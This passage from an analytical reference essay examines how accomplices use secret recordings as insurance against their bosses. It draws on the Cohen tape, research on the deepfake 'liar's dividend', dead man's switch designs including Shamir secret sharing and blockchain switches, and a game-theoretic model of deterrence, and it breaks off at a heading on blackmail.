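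A keeper who relies on a recording therefore has to think about how he made it as well as what is on it. The tapes could still provide leads, and Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger had urged prosecutors to question the people whose voices seemed to be on them and check what they said against events. By 2011 that had produced no evidence that could support the charges without the tapes.

### Michael Cohen's recording of Donald Trump

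In 2016 Michael Cohen, Trump's lawyer and fixer, secretly recorded his boss on an iPhone. A New York jury heard the two-and-a-half-minute recording in May 2024. In it, the two men discuss $150,000 that David Pecker, then publisher of the *National Enquirer*, wanted back. He had paid it to the former Playboy model Karen McDougal for her story of an affair with Trump, so that nobody else would print it.

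Cohen testified that he made the recording on 6 September 2016 to prove to Pecker that Trump planned to repay him, according to Fox News. (Newsday gives the date as 16 June.) He also wanted to keep Pecker "loyal" to Trump. On this account, the recording protected Trump's interests more than Cohen's. The timing fits, because Cohen was still working for Trump and did not turn on him until after the FBI raided his office, home and hotel room (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024).

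The account was also convenient for Cohen, because a prosecution witness who admitted keeping a tape as leverage over his boss would have invited the accusation of blackmail that Theuma later faced. According to the conservative outlet The Blaze, Cohen said under cross-examination that his phone held 95 recordings, including calls with journalists. A man who records that often may have no special purpose for any one tape, so the number isn't clear evidence that he kept them as insurance.

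The recording clearly identified Trump, and Cohen said Trump could be heard suggesting payment in cash. It was weaker evidence of the crime itself, because the 34 charges concerned how Trump's business recorded its repayments to Cohen for a different payment, to the porn actor Stormy Daniels. Cohen himself supplied much of the remaining evidence, including what Fortune (2024) described as a pivotal claim, that Trump directed the payments to protect his campaign.

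Cohen also had to explain why the recording broke off suddenly. He said he had taken an incoming call and already had enough to satisfy Pecker, according to WEIS Radio's *Trump trial live updates*. The jury convicted Trump on all 34 counts, and he appealed. Unlike Melnychenko, Cohen took part in the conversation he recorded, and New York law allows people to record their own conversations without telling anyone else.

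### How the file incriminates its keeper

An accomplice who keeps a secret recording of an order is usually the person receiving it, so a clearer order is also clearer proof that he heard it and went along. He could cut out his own part, but the boss could then disown the recording much more easily. Cohen, who said he had acted on Trump's instructions, pleaded guilty in 2018 to federal charges that included the Daniels payment, six years before the jury heard his tape.

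Making the record can also be a crime. Ukrainian prosecutors opened a criminal case in 2001 against Melnychenko, who made the tapes. KHPG (2011) reported that the court in Kyiv ruled this case lawful less than two weeks after the tapes led it to dismiss the charges against Kuchma.

The keeper may also have to testify about how and why he made the record, as Melnychenko would have had to do before Ukrainian courts could use his recordings. If the file comes out after the keeper's death, as he may have intended, nobody else may be able to give that testimony.

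A keeper who incriminates himself is somewhat easier to believe, because people seldom forge evidence of their own crimes. The argument is weaker if he hopes for a pardon, and weaker still if he has the skills to forge a recording. *An Inconclusive Digital Audio Authenticity Examination* (Koenig and Lacey, 2011) describes 35 encrypted files of telephone calls between two codefendants. One of the men, a forensic audio examiner who headed a professional society's group on authenticity standards, had recorded the other on a system he had developed himself. Koenig, who had earlier examined the Melnychenko tapes, and Lacey could not determine whether the files were authentic.

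### Denial in the age of synthetic media

Bosses called genuine recordings fake long before software could imitate a voice. That claim was sometimes harder to sustain when recordings were on physical tape, which could carry traces of splices, erasures and stops, as Acoustics Today explains. Now that anyone can generate a convincing voice or video, such denials sound more plausible, even when they are false. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit to the guilty the "liar's dividend".

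*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments, with 15,287 American adults, on whether politicians gain support by falsely calling real stories fake. Each participant read or watched a real story about one of four politicians, two from each party, making an insensitive or embarrassing remark. In four of the experiments, the politician then either said nothing or claimed that the story was fake. One version of the claim stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and the other blamed political opponents. Participants then rated how far they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

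Two of the studies, in February 2021 and November 2022, compared text with video. The text versions came from transcripts of the clips, so the content was the same.

| False claim | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody can know what is true" | +0.19 | +0.24 | no significant gain | no significant gain |
| "My opponents are behind this" | +0.15 | +0.21 | no significant gain | +0.14 |

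The figures are gains in support compared with silence, measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's answers spread. Political psychologists treat 0.2 as a medium effect. In the 2021 text groups, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%.

False denials worked better against text than against video, where they mostly failed. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since the politicians in the video groups claimed that someone had made a deepfake, which is a bolder claim than calling an article untrue. How much the claim of fakery adds to an ordinary denial is also unclear. In the one study that compared the two, again using text, the claim of fakery outperformed an apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but its 0.06 advantage over a plain denial was not statistically significant.

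People can also back a politician without believing him. The last study had the clearest measure of belief, a question about whether the politician had really made the remark. Of those who saw no response from him, 44% believed he had, compared with 35% or 36% of those who saw a false claim. The earlier studies used vaguer questions and found no reliable effect on belief.

The experiments with video predate the spread of tools that let anyone generate it. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports a newer test, run in early 2024. In it, 182 people in Germany saw genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false statement that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians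 scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they lied, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised. Participants who read the lie were also more inclined to think that someone had manipulated the video.

That is a large difference, but the comparison makes lying look more effective than it is. An apology admits the fault, and the study had no group in which the politician stayed silent. Only about a sixth of the effect came from people doubting the footage. The sample was small, mostly students, and had no stake in the politicians. The result is a reason to doubt that video is still safe from false denials, but it doesn't overturn the earlier findings.

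Loyalty also affects whether people believe a recording. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) found that people often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined comments on a recording in Sudan that fact-checkers had found to be AI-generated. Of the comments, 37% expressed distrust of the source and only 10.3% mentioned AI. Many people rejected the fake, but mostly because it clashed with their politics, and they would reject a genuine tape for the same reason.

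None of these experiments tested denials of audio-only recordings, the kind that Chen, Theuma and Melnychenko had. The experiments also measured public opinion about embarrassing behaviour, while a boss facing prosecution has to persuade investigators and a court, who can examine the file.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats the dividend as the probability that a recording is fake, given the checks it has passed.

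The model in that 2026 work also allows for recordings that carry a digital signature, which a forger cannot reproduce. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 1,000 damaging recordings are fake, and that a detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 10% of the genuine recordings. Then 810 genuine recordings and 10 fakes pass, so a recording that passes has about a 1% chance of being fake. If 90% of the genuine recordings are signed, only 81 unsigned genuine ones pass with the 10 fakes, and an unsigned recording that passes has an 11% chance of being fake. As signing spreads, a boss will find it harder to deny a signed recording and easier to deny an unsigned one. This would hurt a keeper with an old dictaphone, and one whose phone signs its files may worry that the signature could identify him.

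A boss's claim that a recording is fake can be useful in court even if it fails, because making the claim takes little effort, while disproving it can take experts, original devices and months of work. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) proposes a procedure for the International Criminal Court. The side offering a recording would first show where it came from and make a basic case that it is authentic. An opponent who wanted closer scrutiny would have to give a specific reason to suspect that recording, beyond the fact that fakes exist. The judges would decide how closely to review the recording based on that reason, and the prosecution would still have to prove guilt.

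Dashti also notes that a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can show that nobody has changed the file since the hash was computed, but not that the file was genuine to begin with. Judges therefore need evidence from outside the file, such as witnesses, locations and the history of how the file reached them. A keeper can prepare some of this by saving the original device and recording details that others can check later, such as the date and amount of a payment the boss has yet to make.

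## Storing the file and releasing it automatically

An accomplice has to store his recording and the details that support it where the boss can't reach them, and arrange for their release in case he can no longer release them himself. Theuma carried his evidence in an ice cream tub, and Chen left a tape with friends. More elaborate arrangements depend less on any one person, but each adds people, companies or machines that can fail.

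Much of the technical writing on this problem concerns cryptocurrency. Whoever knows the secret key to a cryptocurrency account controls the money in it, so an owner who wants to leave the money to his children needs the key to reach them only after he dies. A keeper needs almost the same thing for his file, but he also has an enemy trying to prevent its release.

### A sealed copy with someone trusted

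The simplest design is a sealed envelope with instructions to open it if something happens to the owner. *Inheritance and Blockchain* (Prost, 2022) describes a version for cryptocurrency, in which the owner writes down his keys and leaves them with a lawyer in a sealed envelope. This depends entirely on the lawyer's honesty and competence, and if the practice became common, thieves would have a reason to target lawyers. With a safe at home, the owner must instead trust whichever relative opens it, and nobody can take back a password once that relative has read it.

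A keeper's boss would also look first to his lawyer and family for the file. The people who handled Snowden's documents tried to avoid this problem by choosing someone with no visible connection to him. According to The Intercept's *The Strangers Who Got Snowden’s Secrets in the Mail* (2017), the filmmaker Laura Poitras told her friend Dale Maharidge, a journalist, that her anonymous source wanted a postal address in case "something happens to you or me". The authorities were probably watching Poitras's mail, and Maharidge's connection to her ruled him out, so he suggested another reporter, Jessica Bruder.

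The box reached Bruder's apartment building, where thieves often took packages. Snowden had given the sender's name as "B Manning", after the soldier who had leaked documents to WikiLeaks, and a return address one digit away from his own. Bruder passed the box on to Poitras, who gave a backup copy of the files to Maharidge. He hid it in a barrel under an outhouse and later 80 feet up a fir tree, where it became part of a bird's nest.

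At least three other people received copies. One of them, Trevor Timm of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, said nobody had told him a package was coming. An opponent would struggle to guess who such a custodian is, but the custodian may not know that he should act, or when. These copies made the documents likely to survive if the authorities seized the other copies, but they could protect Snowden himself only if somebody was ready to publish on his behalf.

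### An encrypted file with the key held back

Encryption allows a keeper to hand out the file without letting anyone read it. He can give copies to hundreds of people without relying on their discretion, because only the key, which may be no longer than a sentence, has to stay secret until release. But whoever holds the key has the same power as the lawyer with the envelope, and if the key is lost, the copies are useless.

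WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, made this design famous. In July 2010, days after it released tens of thousands of US military logs from Afghanistan, it posted a large encrypted file labelled "insurance" that anyone could download, and did not say what it contained. As far as is known, the key has never been made public. In 2016 its founder, Julian Assange, uploaded another file, of 88 gigabytes, shortly before WikiLeaks published emails from the Democratic National Committee, according to International Business Times' *Edward Snowden dead conspiracy theory claims whistleblower killed after cryptic tweet*.

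A different WikiLeaks file showed how the design can fail. Assange had given *The Guardian* the password to an encrypted copy of 251,287 American diplomatic cables, and two of the newspaper's journalists printed it in a book in February 2011. *The Guardian* said it had understood that the password was temporary, but copies of the encrypted file had spread online, and the password would always open them. By early September anyone could read the cables, including the names of sources that newspapers had removed. If the password to an insurance file leaked this way, its keeper would lose his threat even though no one had harmed him.

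Snowden's arrangement in 2013 seems to have followed this design, though the public evidence is thin. Glenn Greenwald, a journalist who had received documents from him, told The Daily Beast that Snowden had arranged for the people holding his encrypted archives to get access "if anything happens at all" to him. In *Snowden "fabricated digital keys" to get access to NSA servers?*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, the pseudonymous StealthMonger (2013) quotes the interview and asks how anyone could arrange such a thing.

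Greenwald did not explain the arrangement. In a column that Common Dreams (2013) carried, he wrote that he had no access to the "insurance" documents, had no role in any switch, and was only reporting what Snowden said he had done. Schneier on Security's *Snowden's Dead Man's Switch* (2013) quotes him as saying that the plan was "more nuanced" than releasing everything if Snowden died.

Slashdot's *Intelligence Officials Fear Snowden's 'Doomsday' Cache* repeats a more elaborate description that anonymous sources gave Reuters. The sources said that opening the data required several passwords, that at least three people had them, and that the passwords worked only during a brief period each day. Several security experts were sceptical. The time limit is the oddest part, because an ordinary file password works at any hour. Enforcing it would require something besides the file, such as a server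 that refused requests outside that period.

Snowden said in October 2013 that he had given all his files to journalists and taken none to Moscow, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Snowden says 'zero percent chance' that Russia, China have gotten NSA docs*. The following year he denied having a "doomsday cache" and said he held zero documents, Common Dreams (2014) reported. Neither statement rules out a switch, since in Greenwald's account other people held the archives. But no one has publicly shown how the passwords would have reached those people, or that the arrangement was ever complete.

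### A timer that the keeper resets

Somebody or something still has to send out the key. StealthMonger described an earlier proposal for doing this with software. The keeper regularly sends a digitally signed message to a program. If the messages stop, the program releases the secret, perhaps encrypted again so that only chosen recipients can read it.

Another member of the list, James A. Donald, had objected that an opponent could disconnect the computer from the internet. The program would then detect the keeper's silence but be unable to send anything. StealthMonger suggested running it on a widely used public server that would be hard to cut off, but conceded that this was no longer cryptographically strong. The mathematics of a strong design would keep it safe no matter who controlled the machine. A program must have access to a secret to release it, so the people who run the server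 could probably read it, delete it or hand it over. The extra layer of encryption would prevent them from reading the file but not from deleting it.

The keeper also has to trust that the service will outlast the danger. Deathswitch, a website that ran from 2006 to October 2015, stored encrypted emails and sent them if a user ignored several prompts to enter a password. A middleman who set up an account there after a murder in 2010 would have needed a new arrangement five years later, when he might have stopped thinking about the account.

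### Splitting the key among custodians

A single lawyer or server can fail to release the file or release it too early. Giving the key to more people makes a failed release less likely but an early one more likely. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir devised in 1979, reduces both risks. The keeper splits the key into shares and chooses how many are needed to rebuild it. With a three-of-five split, any three custodians can recover the key together, while two who pool their shares learn nothing about it.

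The method relies on the fact that three points fix a parabola and two do not. Suppose the key is the number 42. The keeper picks two more numbers at random, say 5 and 3, and writes the formula 42 + 5x + 3x². He gives each custodian the value at a different x:

| Custodian (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 50 | 64 | 84 | 110 | 142 |

The key is the value at x = 0, which no custodian has. Any three custodians can work out the parabola and calculate that value. For custodians 1, 2 and 3, the calculation simplifies to 3 × 50 − 3 × 64 + 84 = 42.

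If only custodians 1 and 2 cooperate, they can draw a parabola through their two points that meets the axis at 42, and others that meet it at 43 or 1,000. Each guess at the key fits some possible third share, so their two shares give them no reason to prefer one guess to another. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainders after dividing by a large prime, because with ordinary whole numbers the shares would reveal a little about the key.

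Suppose each custodian independently has a 90% chance of delivering his share when the time comes and a 10% chance of selling it beforehand. The table compares four ways of using custodians.

| Arrangement | Release works | Early leak |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian holds the key | 90% | 10% |
| Each of five holds the whole key | 99.999% | 41% |
| Five hold shares, all five needed | 59% | 0.001% |
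| Five hold shares, any three needed | 99.1% | 0.9% |

The chance of release under the three-of-five split is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four or five custodians deliver: 7.3%, 32.8% and 59.0%. The same sum with 10% in place of 90% gives the chance of an early leak. The split cuts the risks of a failed release and an early leak to less than a tenth of what they are with a single custodian.

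These figures hold only if the custodians fail independently, and a keeper's friends often don't. They may belong to the same gang, live in the same town or be afraid of the same man. If there is a 5% chance that one raid or one threat silences all five at once, the chance of release drops from 99.1% to about 94%, and adding more custodians from the same circle would barely raise it. Strangers in different countries are harder to silence together, but they have less reason to care what happens to the keeper.

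A boss can also pay custodians to do nothing. With a three-of-five split, he has to stop three of them, because the other two cannot rebuild the key. If the keeper has a copy of the whole key, anyone who seizes his laptop may be able to read the file without approaching a custodian, though the custodians could still release it.

### Blockchain versions

In a blockchain design, strangers are paid to hold the shares. A blockchain is a record that many computers maintain together, so that no single company can alter it or shut it down. Ethereum, one of the largest, also runs smart contracts, programs that hold money and pay it out according to fixed rules. *ETHTID* (Stengele, Raiber and colleagues, 2021) describes two 2018 projects, Killcord and Kimono, that combined smart contracts with Shamir's method. In both, the person with the secret splits a decryption key among operators of Ethereum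 computers, and a contract rewards them for publishing their shares at a set time and no earlier. The owner of a Killcord file can postpone that time by checking in, which makes Killcord a dead man's switch. By 2021, work on Killcord seemed to be continuing, but Kimono appeared to be defunct.

The smart contract can't hold the secret itself, since anyone can read the blockchain. It can keep the schedule, collect deposits from the share-holders and punish those who break the rules. Stengele and colleagues built a contract like this for groups of people who want to disclose information simultaneously on a fixed date, and calculated that it could handle more than 200 share-holders. They acknowledge that it can't stop share-holders from communicating privately. If enough of them pool their shares, they can reconstruct the secret before the release date.

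Sarcophagus uses layers of encryption instead of shares. As Prost's 2022 paper on inheritance explains, the owner first encrypts the file so that only the intended recipient can open it, then adds an outer layer that only a paid operator, called an archaeologist, can remove. The owner has to renew the outer layer before each deadline. If he misses a deadline, the archaeologist removes the layer and the recipient can read the file. The archaeologist never sees the contents, but the owner has to choose the recipient in advance, and the recipient has to keep his key safe for as long as the arrangement lasts.

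All these systems rely on money to keep strangers honest. In *Baryonic Keys and the Inheritance of Crypto-Assets*, Prost (2026) analyzes his own earlier protocol and argues that people holding shares will sell them once a bribe exceeds what they expect to lose from their deposits. The sale can go unnoticed because pooling shares leaves no trace. His arguments are informal, but this one applies especially to insurance files, because an operator's deposit has to be small enough for ordinary people to put down, and a boss facing life in prison could pay many times that amount.

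An attacker can also bribe the people who run validators, the computers that decide which transactions enter the blockchain, to ignore a transaction until a deadline passes. Prost worries that a greedy heir could block the owner's proof that he is alive. Someone who wanted an insurance file released could likewise block the keeper's check-ins. Schneier feared that someone might kill Snowden to get his documents released, but blocking check-ins would trigger the release without a killing. The boss would instead want to delay the shares after a real trigger, but he would have to keep paying for as long as he wanted silence.

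### Silence and harm

All the timed designs share a basic flaw. The keeper wants the file released if someone harms him, but a timer can detect only a missed check-in. He may miss one for some other reason, or be harmed while the check-ins continue.

The more common problem is a keeper who misses a check-in for a harmless reason. Suppose he checks in once a week and has a 1% chance of missing each check-in because he is ill, travelling or forgetful. His chance of making all 52 check-ins in a year is 0.99^52, or about 59%. If a single miss releases the file, the chance of a false release that year is about 41%. He can reduce it by requiring several misses in a row.

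| Misses in a row before release | False release within a year | Time from last check-in to release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 1 week |
| 2 | 0.5% | 2 weeks |
| 3 | 0.005% | 3 weeks |

A false release may get the keeper convicted along with the boss, and after that he can no longer threaten to release the file. Waiting for three missed weekly check-ins instead of one makes a false release less likely, but it gives a boss who has killed the keeper two extra weeks to search his home and find his custodians.

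The 0.005% is also too low, because it treats each missed check-in as independent, and a man in a coma misses all of them. If the keeper has a 2% chance each year of spending more than three weeks in hospital, unable to reach a computer, his annual risk of a false release is about 2%, however well the rule handles forgetfulness. To cover a two-month illness he would need to wait two months, which would also delay the file's release by two months after a murder. Prost (2026) describes the same trade-off in inheritance services, where a short delay may open the estate of someone in hospital and a long one holds up every genuine inheritance.

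It is harder to deal with cases where the keeper is harmed but the check-ins continue. A boss can force a captive keeper to check in, or do it for him with his password or signing key. A commenter on Schneier on Security suggested a duress signal, such as a second password that seems to work normally but warns the custodians. Custodians who know the keeper could also insist on talking to him and listen for fear in his voice, which an automatic system can't do.

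People can misread signals too. On 5 August 2016, Snowden posted a 64-character code on Twitter, then deleted it. The Russian outlet Sputnik reported that it might be a dead man's switch, and some people concluded that he was dead. Greenwald replied that he was fine, and the journalist Barton Gellman said the message had a private meaning, International Business Times reported. Anyone holding an archive and waiting for such a code would have had to decide within hours whether to believe the rumour or the denial.

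Several designs try to detect death. Prost's 2022 review of existing services includes Ternoa, a French start-up whose smart contract responds to official death registers. Prost objects that it is easier to hack a register or bribe an official than to break a distributed system, and that each country's register works differently. A more basic problem for insurance files is that a victim whose body has not been found may have no death certificate. Gongadze's body was not found for about two months. Chen was arrested, so a system that relied on death registers would not have released his tape.

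In *On the Heritage of Crypto Assets*, Prost (2022) proposes that witnesses bet that the owner has died. They transfer coins to a special account, and once the total reaches a threshold, a waiting period begins. If the owner moves money from his main account during that period, this shows he is alive, and the witnesses can lose their coins. A rich attacker could reach the threshold alone while the owner was too ill to respond.

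Prost's 2026 revision adds a human check. After the waiting period, a custodian close to the owner has to take a measurement from a physical object and publish a key derived from it. Otherwise the process stops, so a false alarm that the owner doesn't answer won't release the file by default. Each custodian also has to show once a year that he still has a readable copy, so the owner learns of a lost copy in time to replace it. The physical object is so far only a design, and its figures are untested.

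For an ordinary estate, withholding the file when nobody confirms the death is the safe choice, but for an insurance file it is also what the boss wants. To prevent the release, he would need to silence only the people who can confirm the keeper's death. A keeper could require confirmation from any two of five custodians, using the same arithmetic as before, but he still has to decide whether he fears a false release more than no release.

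### Whether the boss can check that a switch exists

In a second post, *dead man switch*, StealthMonger (2013) compared a software switch with a lawyer who has secret instructions. An opponent can inspect open-source software and confirm that it will release the secret when the messages stop. He can't inspect the lawyer's instructions unless he knows who the lawyer is, and then he can interfere with the lawyer. StealthMonger added that the NSA still could not safely assume such instructions were a bluff.

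The comparison slightly overstates software's advantage. The boss can read the code to confirm that the switch would work, but he also has to know that this keeper is running it and on which machine, and once he knows the machine, he can interfere with that too. A blockchain version works better because the boss can watch the check-ins arrive and see how much money the operators have deposited, and he would have to corrupt many strangers at once to shut it down.

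The boss cannot tell from any of this what is in the file, since encrypted evidence looks the same as encrypted rubbish. The keeper can address this by playing him part of a recording, which shows that the recording exists but not that anyone else has a copy. Fenech seems to have been in this position with Theuma's tapes.

Snowden's opponents faced a similar uncertainty on a larger scale. In the interview that Common Dreams reported, he mocked officials for telling Congress that he "could have" or "may have" taken records, and said they knew he did not have 1.7 million files. He claimed that the agency's auditing was too poor to know what he had. If so, the agency, despite its enormous resources, could not tell from its own systems what he could release, let alone whether a switch would release it.

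A keeper could demonstrate the mechanism by deliberately missing a check-in on a second, smaller switch that sends out something harmless. Prost's 2026 design includes a rehearsal of this kind, in which heirs claim a small sum while the owner is alive. A boss who watched a demonstration would have good reason to believe that the larger switch works. But he would also learn the length of the delay and perhaps where the file went, so the keeper would have to change both afterwards.

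## When the threat of release protects the keeper

A boss who hears that an accomplice keeps a file on him has to work out whether harming the accomplice would leave him better or worse off. Even a very damaging file gives him no reason to hold back if he expects it to come out whatever he does.

### A small model of the boss's choice

The following model is this reference's own, with made-up numbers. It uses four quantities:

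- L is the boss's loss if the file comes out.
- q is the chance that it comes out if he harms the keeper.
- r is the chance that it comes out if he leaves the keeper alone.
- G is his net gain from harming the keeper, apart from the file. It includes getting rid of a witness, minus the risk of punishment for the new crime.

If the boss harms the keeper, he gains G and can expect to lose q × L. If he leaves him alone, he can expect to lose r × L. Harm therefore doesn't pay when

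(q − r) × L > G

The left-hand side is the extra loss the boss suffers by harming the keeper. Suppose L is 100 and G is 20. A keeper with reliable custodians and good reasons to stay quiet might have a q of 0.9 and an r of 0.1, so harming the keeper would bring the boss an extra loss of 80 and a gain of 20. Then the police close in, and the boss expects the keeper to trade the file for a lighter sentence. If r rises to 0.8, the extra loss falls to 10 and the boss is better off harming the keeper, even though the tape, the custodians and the switch haven't changed. With these numbers, the protection ends once r passes 0.7.

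| Situation | L | q | r | Extra loss from harm | Does harm pay (G = 20)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable custodians, keeper likely to stay silent | 100 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 80 | No |
| The same file, but the keeper is close to arrest | 100 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | Yes |
| One copy, which the boss could probably find | 100 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 | Yes |
| Investigators already know most of the secret | 20 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 16 | Yes |

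An approaching arrest probably raises G as well, because the boss gains more from silencing a witness who is about to talk. The keeper's protection would then be weakest when he needs it most.

Theuma's tapes may have been in this state by the autumn of 2019. By then he wanted a pardon, so r was high, and no known custodian held a full set, so q may have been low. Nobody has shown that Fenech ever meant to harm him, but the tapes would have been a poor deterrent in those weeks against anyone who did. That makes it a little less likely that the tapes kept him alive, though a would-be killer might have believed that copies existed.

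G can also be so large that no file would protect its keeper. A commenter on Schneier on Security argued that the US government cared less about stopping the release of Snowden's documents than about punishing him, to show future leakers that nothing would protect them. An agency with thousands of employees who could copy its secrets gains more from that deterrent than a man with one accomplice does. In the first example above, the file would no longer protect its keeper once the value of deterrence raised G above 80.

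### What the boss has to know and believe

All four quantities are the boss's estimates. If he doesn't know about the file, he will think that killing the keeper makes exposure less likely, however good the custodians are.

The boss doesn't need to be certain that the keeper is telling the truth. Suppose he thinks there is one chance in four that the keeper is. His expected extra loss is then a quarter of 80, or 20, which equals his gain. Any stronger suspicion should hold him back. If L were 1,000 instead of 100, any suspicion above 2.5% would be enough. StealthMonger had this in mind when arguing that the NSA could not safely treat talk of secret release instructions as a bluff.

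Something like this seems to have happened with Snowden. Reuters reported in November 2013 that American and British officials were worried about his supposed "doomsday" cache, which they said included the names of intelligence personnel. He had announced the month before that he no longer had any files.

Officials can also overestimate L. Barton Gellman of The Washington Post interviewed Snowden in Moscow that December, and the mailing list Political Waves (2013) reposted his article in *They want total awareness*. Gellman reported that James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, had told a closed meeting about a review of earlier espionage cases, which found that dire early forecasts of damage had seldom come true. A keeper's file may therefore protect him more than its contents warrant, at least until the boss has had time to study the damage calmly.

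If a bare claim were enough, though, every accomplice would make one. In the example above, a boss who thinks fewer than a quarter of such claims are true can safely ignore them all, including the true ones. A keeper with a real file then has to prove that it exists.

The boss must also believe that someone would release the file. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, analyzed this problem in a 1959 lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*. He described a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept the outcome or punish him. Punishing the victim usually hurts the threatener too, so the victim has reason to doubt the threat. Ellsberg said the threatener can overcome this doubt by binding himself irrevocably, putting up something he will forfeit if he backs down, leaving the victim unsure what the threatener's rational choice would be,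 or seeming irrational (or actually being so).

A dead man's switch comes closest to the first method. Releasing a file that incriminates him would ruin a living keeper, but once he is dead he can't be ruined and the boss can't talk him out of it. The fourth method has a drawback for a keeper, because a boss who thinks a man might release a file on impulse will believe his threats but also doubt his promise to keep quiet, so q and r rise together. Theuma, who wept in his car and talked of dying, may well have seemed capable of releasing his tapes that way.

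### Why the boss has to expect silence

Keeping r low is difficult because the keeper may have many reasons to release the file while he is safe. He might want a pardon, feel guilty or quarrel with a custodian. A leaker may want the public to know, in which case the material he most wants published protects him least.

Snowden's documents illustrate this. In June 2013 Greenwald told Eli Lake of The Daily Beast that people around the world held copies to ensure that the stories "will inevitably be published". If so, killing Snowden would hardly have changed whether those stories came out. In an Associated Press interview the next month, published in the Las Vegas Review-Journal as *Journalist* (2013), Greenwald described another set of documents, "blueprints" of how the NSA worked, which Snowden had insisted that nobody publish. Because its r was low, only this second set could have deterred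 anyone.

The boss would presumably prefer to buy the file and end the threat. But a digital recording leaves no trace of how many copies its owner has made, so a keeper who hands over the phone and truthfully swears that nothing is left can't prove it. The boss goes on fearing exposure for as long as the secret matters. If he puts the risk at 5% a year, the chance of exposure is 40% over ten years and 64% over twenty. At 8% a year it reaches 81% over twenty years, which is past the point where the file in the example stops protecting its keeper. This calculation gives a loss twenty years away the same weight as one tomorrow, which few bosses would do. Still, the boss has a lasting motive to look for copies, and the keeper has no way to leave the arrangement.

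The same uncertainty can help a keeper who has destroyed everything. The boss still has something to fear as long as he thinks there is a fair chance that a copy survives.

When American officials discussed a deal with Snowden, Rick Ledgett, the NSA's incoming deputy director, said he would favour negotiating an amnesty in return for "assurances that the remainder of the data could be secured", Gellman reported. Susan Rice, the national security adviser, dismissed the idea. Even if she had agreed, Snowden could only have promised to secure the data, because other people held copies that he couldn't recall.

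Most files also lose value over time. Another commenter on Schneier's post thought Snowden's protection would weaken every month, because the government would have more time to break into the arrangement and the information in it would become outdated. The NSA could change the systems that the blueprints described. If q and r stay at 0.9 and 0.1, the file stops protecting its keeper once L falls below 25. A recording of someone ordering a murder should keep its value longer, unless the police learn the same thing from another witness.

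### When someone else wants the file released

Schneier's worry that someone might kill Snowden to get his documents released follows from the same arithmetic. The gap between q and r that deters the boss gives a third party who would benefit from the release (the rival) a reason to kill the keeper. Suppose the release is worth 50 to the rival, and the effort and risk of the killing are equivalent to a loss of 30. With q at 0.9 and r at 0.1, he gains 0.8 × 50, or 40, which is more than he loses.

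The keeper could respond by making the switch less reliable. If the gap were 0.5 instead of 0.8, the boss would expect an extra loss of 50 for a gain of 20, and the rival would expect a gain of 25 for a cost of 30, so neither would harm the keeper. The keeper is safe from both as long as the gap is between 0.2 and 0.6. If the rival's cost were only 8, however, the rival would act at any gap above 0.16 and the boss at any gap below 0.2, so no setting of the switch would protect the keeper from both.

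The objection is serious only if such a rival exists. Techdirt thought the danger came mostly from individuals who hated the United States or wanted chaos, and less from hostile governments. Commenters on Schneier's post gave reasons to agree. A foreign intelligence service able to kill Snowden could probably get the documents from him or his custodians, and would usually gain more by keeping them secret than by seeing them published. Anyone hoping for publication would also want to be fairly sure that the files contained nothing damaging to him. In a criminal organisation, the most likely rival may be a deputy who would take over if the boss went to prison. He might know about the file, and he could easily reach the keeper.

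Greenwald called press descriptions of the switch "overly simplistic" in the interview with the Associated Press, four days before Schneier's post. He said the "more nuanced" arrangement was meant only to guard against the United States killing Snowden and to make sure that nobody had an incentive to kill him. Schneier quoted this explanation in his post and was not reassured.

The nuance would answer Schneier's objection if it meant that custodians would look into a death before publishing. Suppose they would release the file with probability 0.9 if the boss had killed the keeper, but only 0.2 if someone else had. The rival's expected gain falls to 0.1 × 50, or 5, while the boss still faces an extra loss of 80. But the custodians would have to know who did it. Techdirt pointed out that if anyone killed Snowden, people would assume that Washington had ordered it, and nobody would believe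 the denial. A rival could rely on that. The boss could also arrange a convincing accident, and if the custodians blamed someone else, his extra loss would be only 10. Custodians who use their judgement protect the keeper from Schneier's rival better than an automatic switch does, but a careful boss can fool them more easily.

Several commenters on Schneier's post replied instead that the boss would have to protect the keeper from everyone else. In the first example, the boss is 80 worse off if anybody kills the keeper, so if a rival has a 10% chance of succeeding, it is worth spending up to 8 to stop him. But the surest way to guard a man is to lock him up. The Discourse.net blog post *Thoughts on Snowden's Dead Man's Switch* repeats a comment that the arrangement made capturing Snowden more urgent, in case somebody else killed him first. A switch that responds only to the keeper's death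 could therefore make his arrest more likely. One that also responds to his arrest would avoid this, but a government that has charged him with crimes would then have to leave him free to prevent the release.

Snowden came to describe the idea much as Schneier had. When Gellman asked him about a dead man's switch, he made a face and declined to answer, then sent an encrypted message saying, "That sounds more like a suicide switch." He added that it wouldn't make sense. His confidants told Gellman that a switch would give anyone who wanted the documents a reason to kill him. A keeper afraid of rivals would have good reason to deny in public that he had a switch, whether or not he did, so the message is weak evidence that Snowden had none. But it fits with his insistence that he didn't want the documents published in bulk, and Gellman thought there were strong reasons to doubt that a switch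 existed.

### From protection to blackmail

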